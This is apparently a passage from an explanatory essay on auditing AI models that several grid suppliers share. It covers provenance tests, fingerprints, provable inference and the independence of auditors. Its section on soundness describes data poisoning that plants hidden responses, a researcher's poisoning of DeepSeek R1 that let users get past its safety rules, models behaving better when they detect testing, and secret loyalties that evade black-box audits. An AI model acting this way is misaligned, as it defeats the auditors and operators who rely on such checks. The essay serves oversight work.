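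Pooling logs from many companies would also create a security risk, because an attacker who obtained them could learn which supplier runs each power grid and which engineers can change its models. Hackers have stolen sensitive government records before. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed the theft of data on 21.5 million people, mostly from background checks for security clearance. A shared record could also help rival suppliers learn one another's customers and prices.

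Companies can check whether they have administrators or payment cards in common without pooling all their records. A and B could each use a secret key to turn these identifiers into codes. They would share the key with each other but not with the authority that compares the codes. The authority would see only whether any codes matched, and would ask for the underlying records if they did. Without the key, it could work out the card numbers by having a computer try every possible one. The owner of A and B could still supply false identifiers, so the authority would do better to collect the codes from the companies' cloud providers and banks, which have less reason to lie.

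## Auditing models that many companies share

Logs can record who changed a model, but not what the model has learned. Finding that out requires examining the model itself. The grid operator would want the examination to determine whether C's product runs on B's model and whether that model is sound, meaning free of dangerous faults and hidden goals. These are separate questions, because B and C could share an excellent model or each have a bad one of its own.

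### Comparing weights

A provenance test checks whether one model derives from another, and is easiest when the auditor has both models' weights. Developers usually start pre-training from random weights, so separately trained models have unrelated weights in the same position. C started from B's weights instead, and fine-tuning usually changes most weights only a little, so an auditor who compared the two files position by position would find them nearly identical.

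A supplier can disguise a copied model by rearranging its internal units along with their connections. This changes the order of the weights but not the model's answers, so the auditor has to match up the units before comparing weights. Comparing weights cannot detect distillation if the student model starts from its own random weights, because it copies none from its teacher.

Getting the weights is often the harder part. C may treat its model as its most valuable asset and refuse to give a customer a copy. The operator could propose that an outside auditor compare the files on a machine with no internet connection and report only whether they match.

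### Comparing answers

Without the weights, an auditor has to rely on what the products answer. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test that requires only the ability to send prompts. For B and C it would work like this:

1. The auditor writes a large number of short, random prompts with no obvious next word. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model continues it with "be".
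2. The auditor sends every prompt to C's model, to B's model and to a set of control models that have no connection with C, and notes only the first word (or piece of a word) of each reply.
3. For B's model and each control, the auditor calculates the share of prompts on which the first word matches C's.
4. The auditor checks whether C matches B significantly more often than it matches any of the controls.

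The controls are necessary because models often agree anyway. In one collection that Nikolić and colleagues studied, the most similar pair of pre-trained models gave the same first word on 64 per cent of prompts.

To decide whether a gap is significant, they use a z-test, a standard way of comparing two proportions. Let μ_B be the share of T prompts on which C matches B, μ_i the share on which C matches control i, and p the average of the two. The usual formula is

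z = (μ_B − μ_i) / √(2p(1 − p) / T)

Suppose C matches B on 52 per cent of 1,000 prompts and matches the closest control on 40 per cent. Then p is 0.46 and z is about 5.4. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in ten million times. With only 50 prompts, the same percentages would give a z of 1.2, and chance would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten.

Ten controls require ten comparisons, and each could pass by chance. To account for this, the Holm–Bonferroni correction orders the comparisons by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce such a gap. The smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05/10, the next no more than 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. C counts as related to B only if all ten comparisons pass.

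Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 open models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 per cent of the reported links were real, and the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the links that existed. Using more prompts revealed more real links but also produced more false ones, because the test became sensitive enough to pick up resemblances between models with no common origin. When the auditor already suspected one particular parent, as the operator might suspect B, almost all the reported links were real.

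Poorly chosen controls can make the test report false links. With four controls picked at random from the more varied of the two collections, fewer than one in ten reported links were real. If an auditor compared C only with general chatbots, C's ordinary knowledge of power grids might look like evidence that it descends from B. The controls should therefore include other models trained on switching.

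### Looking for inherited mistakes

Chat products cause a further problem because their software wraps each question in a template that marks where the user's turn begins, which can change the first word of the reply. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) avoid this by asking models multiple-choice questions and comparing the options they choose.

Correct answers are weak evidence that one model was derived from another, since any good model will give them. Zhang and colleagues therefore search a pool of 3,000 questions and pick 40 that the suspected parent model gets wrong. The parent must choose the same wrong option confidently, whatever order the options appear in, and an unrelated model must rarely choose it. In one example, a model derived from Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen model did so on 10. On 40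 randomly chosen questions, the derived model matched the parent on 32 and the separately trained model on 21.

They then used 56 open models to compare their method, also called Stemma, with earlier tests. The table shows how many related pairs each test found when its threshold was set so that it wrongly linked 1 per cent of unrelated pairs.

| Suspected parent | Test by Nikolić and colleagues | Stemma |
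|---|---|---|
| Base models without chat training | 2% | 92% |
| Chat-trained models | 33% | 86% |
| All | 19% | 88% |

The older test probably did so badly in the first row because the researchers used a template to question many of the suspects but not the parent. When they questioned every model without a template, the older test separated related from unrelated pairs slightly better overall than Stemma did.

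A match is more trustworthy when the link was already likely. If the operator initially puts the chance that C built on B's model at 10 per cent, a match on Stemma would raise it to about 91 per cent, and no match would lower it to about 1.4 per cent. If the operator had no particular suspicion and put the chance at 1 per cent, a match would raise it only to about 47 per cent. The operator's next step would then be to ask C for its training records. Zhang and colleagues also warn against basing a decision solely on a score, since a false accusation could do a company legal and reputational harm.

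### What weakens these tests

Comparing answers works only if a model still resembles its parent after further training. In the two collections of open models, the true parent was the most similar model in 93 and 89 per cent of cases. In the rest, another model was more similar, so extra prompts would not have helped. Heavy training makes the resemblance harder to find. These tests assume that the second company did much less work than the first, but Cursor put about three times as much computing power into Composer 2 as had gone into its Kimi base. None of the models in either study had more than 14 billion weights, so the error rates may not hold for a product as large as Composer.

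Distillation probably weakens the tests more. The Stemma trials included distilled models, but the 88 per cent detection rate covers every method of deriving a model. A developer trains a student model on the teacher's answers to the prompts it sent, so the student may never pick up the teacher's mistakes in other subjects. A student may also have several teachers.

The main obstacle at the grid is that C's product shows only a verdict on each proposed step, so an auditor cannot ask it a history question or read the first word of its reply. Zhang and colleagues note that their approach should work wherever a model has to choose from a fixed set of answers. The operator could therefore invent switching steps that B's model confidently gets wrong and see whether C's product makes the same mistakes. Nobody has tried this, and an unrelated system would agree by chance more often with two options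 than with four. To choose good questions, the auditor would also need the probabilities behind B's answers. Anyone can calculate these if B's weights are public, but otherwise B would have to help.

Neither study covers a supplier that is trying to pass. Stemma's questions come from a well-known public set, so C could train its model to answer them differently. A private set would make this harder.

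A match also does not show who copied whom. C's model may come from B's, B's may come from C's, or both may come from another company's. This hardly matters to the operator, since the two systems are poor checks on each other in every case.

### Fingerprints and proofs from the developer

B could make descendants of its model easier to recognise by planting a fingerprint. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives the example of a model that has memorised a random string of ones and zeros. If the string had 40 digits, an unrelated model would have about one chance in a trillion of producing it. But B would have to change its model before releasing it, and later training by another company might erase the fingerprint.

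The same paper develops a test that needs no planted string. It works because examples a model sees late in training weaken the traces of earlier ones. If B shuffled its training data and recorded the order, an auditor could check whether text from C's product overlaps more with the late examples than with the early ones. Text from a model with no connection to B should show no relation to that order. The auditor would need B's records, but only ordinary output from C's product.

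With a hosted model, the supplier could show the auditor one model and answer customers with another. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic remedy in which the supplier commits to a particular model and sends a proof with each answer that this model produced it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times. The operator could reduce this by requiring proofs for a random one in a hundred decisions, which would add 70 to 95 per cent to the total computation.

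Proofs like these would have exposed Moonshot's alleged forwarding of Kimi customers' requests to Claude. They would not show where a model came from, so C could prove that every verdict came from its own model, even though it had built that model on B's.

### Checking whether the model is sound

*AI Integrity* distinguishes audits of the training data from tests of a model's behaviour and analysis of its weights. Each can find things the others miss.

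Auditors may be able to learn what somebody tried to teach a model by running filters over its training data and checking records of where each part came from. But the harmful part can be very small. *AI Integrity* cites research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden response in models of several sizes. If 250 malicious documents lay among 100 million, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing one. Harmful data may also come from someone outside the developer. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety rules.

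Behavioural tests are good at finding frequent faults, such as a general political slant, but they can easily miss a response that depends on one rare condition. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the reasons why testing a finished model is not enough.

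An auditor with the weights can also study the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while producing an answer. This might show, for example, that B's model reacts strongly to one person's name in tasks unrelated to that person. Such a reaction would justify further investigation but wouldn't prove that the model has a hidden goal.

A 2025 trial suggests that auditors' success depends heavily on what they can access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a planted goal, and three found it. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, point out that auditors succeeded only with access to the weights and training data. The team that failed could only question the model. The trial used only one model, and the teams knew there was something to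 find. An auditor of B's model would not know whether there was, and would have to decide when to stop looking.

The 2026 study *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that audits limited to questioning a model mostly missed narrow secret loyalties, while checks of the training data did better.

The operator should therefore ask what the auditor had access to as well as what the auditor concluded. A finding of no hidden goal is much weaker evidence if the auditor spent a week questioning the model than if they searched its training data.

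### One audit for many products

Suppose a full audit costs $2 million and 40 products use the same base model. Auditing every product from scratch would cost $80 million. If the suppliers split the cost of a single audit of the base model, each would pay $50,000, which a small company like C might be able to afford. The auditor could publish a hash of the weights, and each supplier could then show that its training had started from the file the auditor examined.

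The shared audit would describe the base model before anyone changed it. Fine-tuning can introduce new errors or weaken safeguards, and even different instructions can change a model's behavior, as in the experiment where a model wrote about wolves under the name ChatGPT but hardly ever under the name Qwen. C would still have to check the switching logs it used for training, test the finished model on switching steps, and test the software that turns the model's reply into a verdict. These checks are smaller than a full audit because they cover only what C added, but C would have to repeat them after every update. If C rented a hosted model that B could change at any time, the shared audit might soon be out of date.

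When an audit finds a fault, provenance tests can help trace which products may have inherited it. Nikolić and colleagues note that the auditor can query the base model and the controls once and reuse their replies for every product tested. With ten controls and 3,000 prompts, testing 40 products separately would take 1.44 million queries, while reusing the replies would take 153,000. In their experiments, choosing prompts on which models tend to disagree reduced the number of prompts needed from 3,000 to about 500.

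A mistake in a shared audit also affects every supplier that relies on it. If the auditor misses a fault in the base model, all 40 suppliers can show buyers the same reassuring certificate. A second audit by an unconnected team would cost each supplier another $50,000, which would probably be worth it for a model that several critical systems depend on.

### Who pays the auditor

Good access is of limited use if the auditor depends on the company it examines. FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems for testing AI models, is a well-known example of an undisclosed financial link. The research institute Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI's funding. Epoch AI disclosed the funding in December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on the test. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

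Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged that Epoch should have been more open, and explained that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke this agreement. But until the funding was disclosed, people who compared o3's score with those of rival models could not take it into account, and neither could some of the mathematicians who had written the problems.

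Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A buyer could also require the auditor to name its beneficial owner, in case the person who controls A and B also controls the auditor.

Government auditors have their own conflicts of interest. Dillingham and colleagues argue that US agencies have good reason to look for models that favour a company or a foreign state, but little reason to look for models that favour the officials in charge of those agencies. The government also has a lot of power over developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up a separate team of evaluators, and they want independent researchers to test the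 public versions of the models in the meantime.

### Outside auditors at the largest developers

Several developers have recently given outsiders internal access to examine their work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give details of their pilots.

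| Developer | Auditor | Access | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Employee-like | Risks from its models and its safety practices |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, with agreed limits | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |

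Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can remove confidential details. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

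Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks this trust is misplaced. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. These are good reasons to want a second auditor. But METR's openness about its ties and about the redactions lets outsiders judge how much weight to give its findings, whereas Epoch AI's first announcement of FrontierMath did not let them do so.

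In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged "employee level" access for outside researchers, but the company's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of auditors but concludes that the arrangement falls short of the pledge. Apollo Research did secure the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

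Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before auditors publish them. This is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit. But in the meantime, a grid operator whose supplier had built on the model would be running it without knowing it was flawed.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, a deadline set by the White House, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place a month later. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The controls are meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline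 for external auditor*.

The stated aims of these arrangements are to examine how models behave and how developers handle safety, not who owns the developers or which suppliers they share. An auditor with employee-like access might come across a cloud contract or the origin of a base model, but would have no particular duty to investigate it. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is unusually well placed to notice a weakness they share. But confidentiality might prevent it from telling either company about the other, and any blind spot in its methods would affect both audits. None of these arrangements cover small suppliers such as A, B and C.

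### What audits would find at the grid

Suppose the grid operator requires all three suppliers to give their weights and training data to an auditor it chooses. The auditor would quickly find that C's model came from B's, and the operator would know not to treat the two models' verdicts as independent.

Comparing A's model with the other two would reveal no match, because the owner of A and B paid for separate models. If the operator learned that B and C share a model, it might mistakenly drop C, because C's version is the copy, and be left with two suppliers owned by the same person.

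An audit of B's base model would also help C. If the auditor found that the model had learned something false about transformers, both suppliers could correct it, and C would need only a smaller check of its own training. The auditor might also discover the hidden owner if A's and B's models favoured the same person. But an owner who planned only to shut both systems down on the same night, or to combine what their customers had revealed, would not need to change either model. The auditor could then truthfully report that both models were sound.
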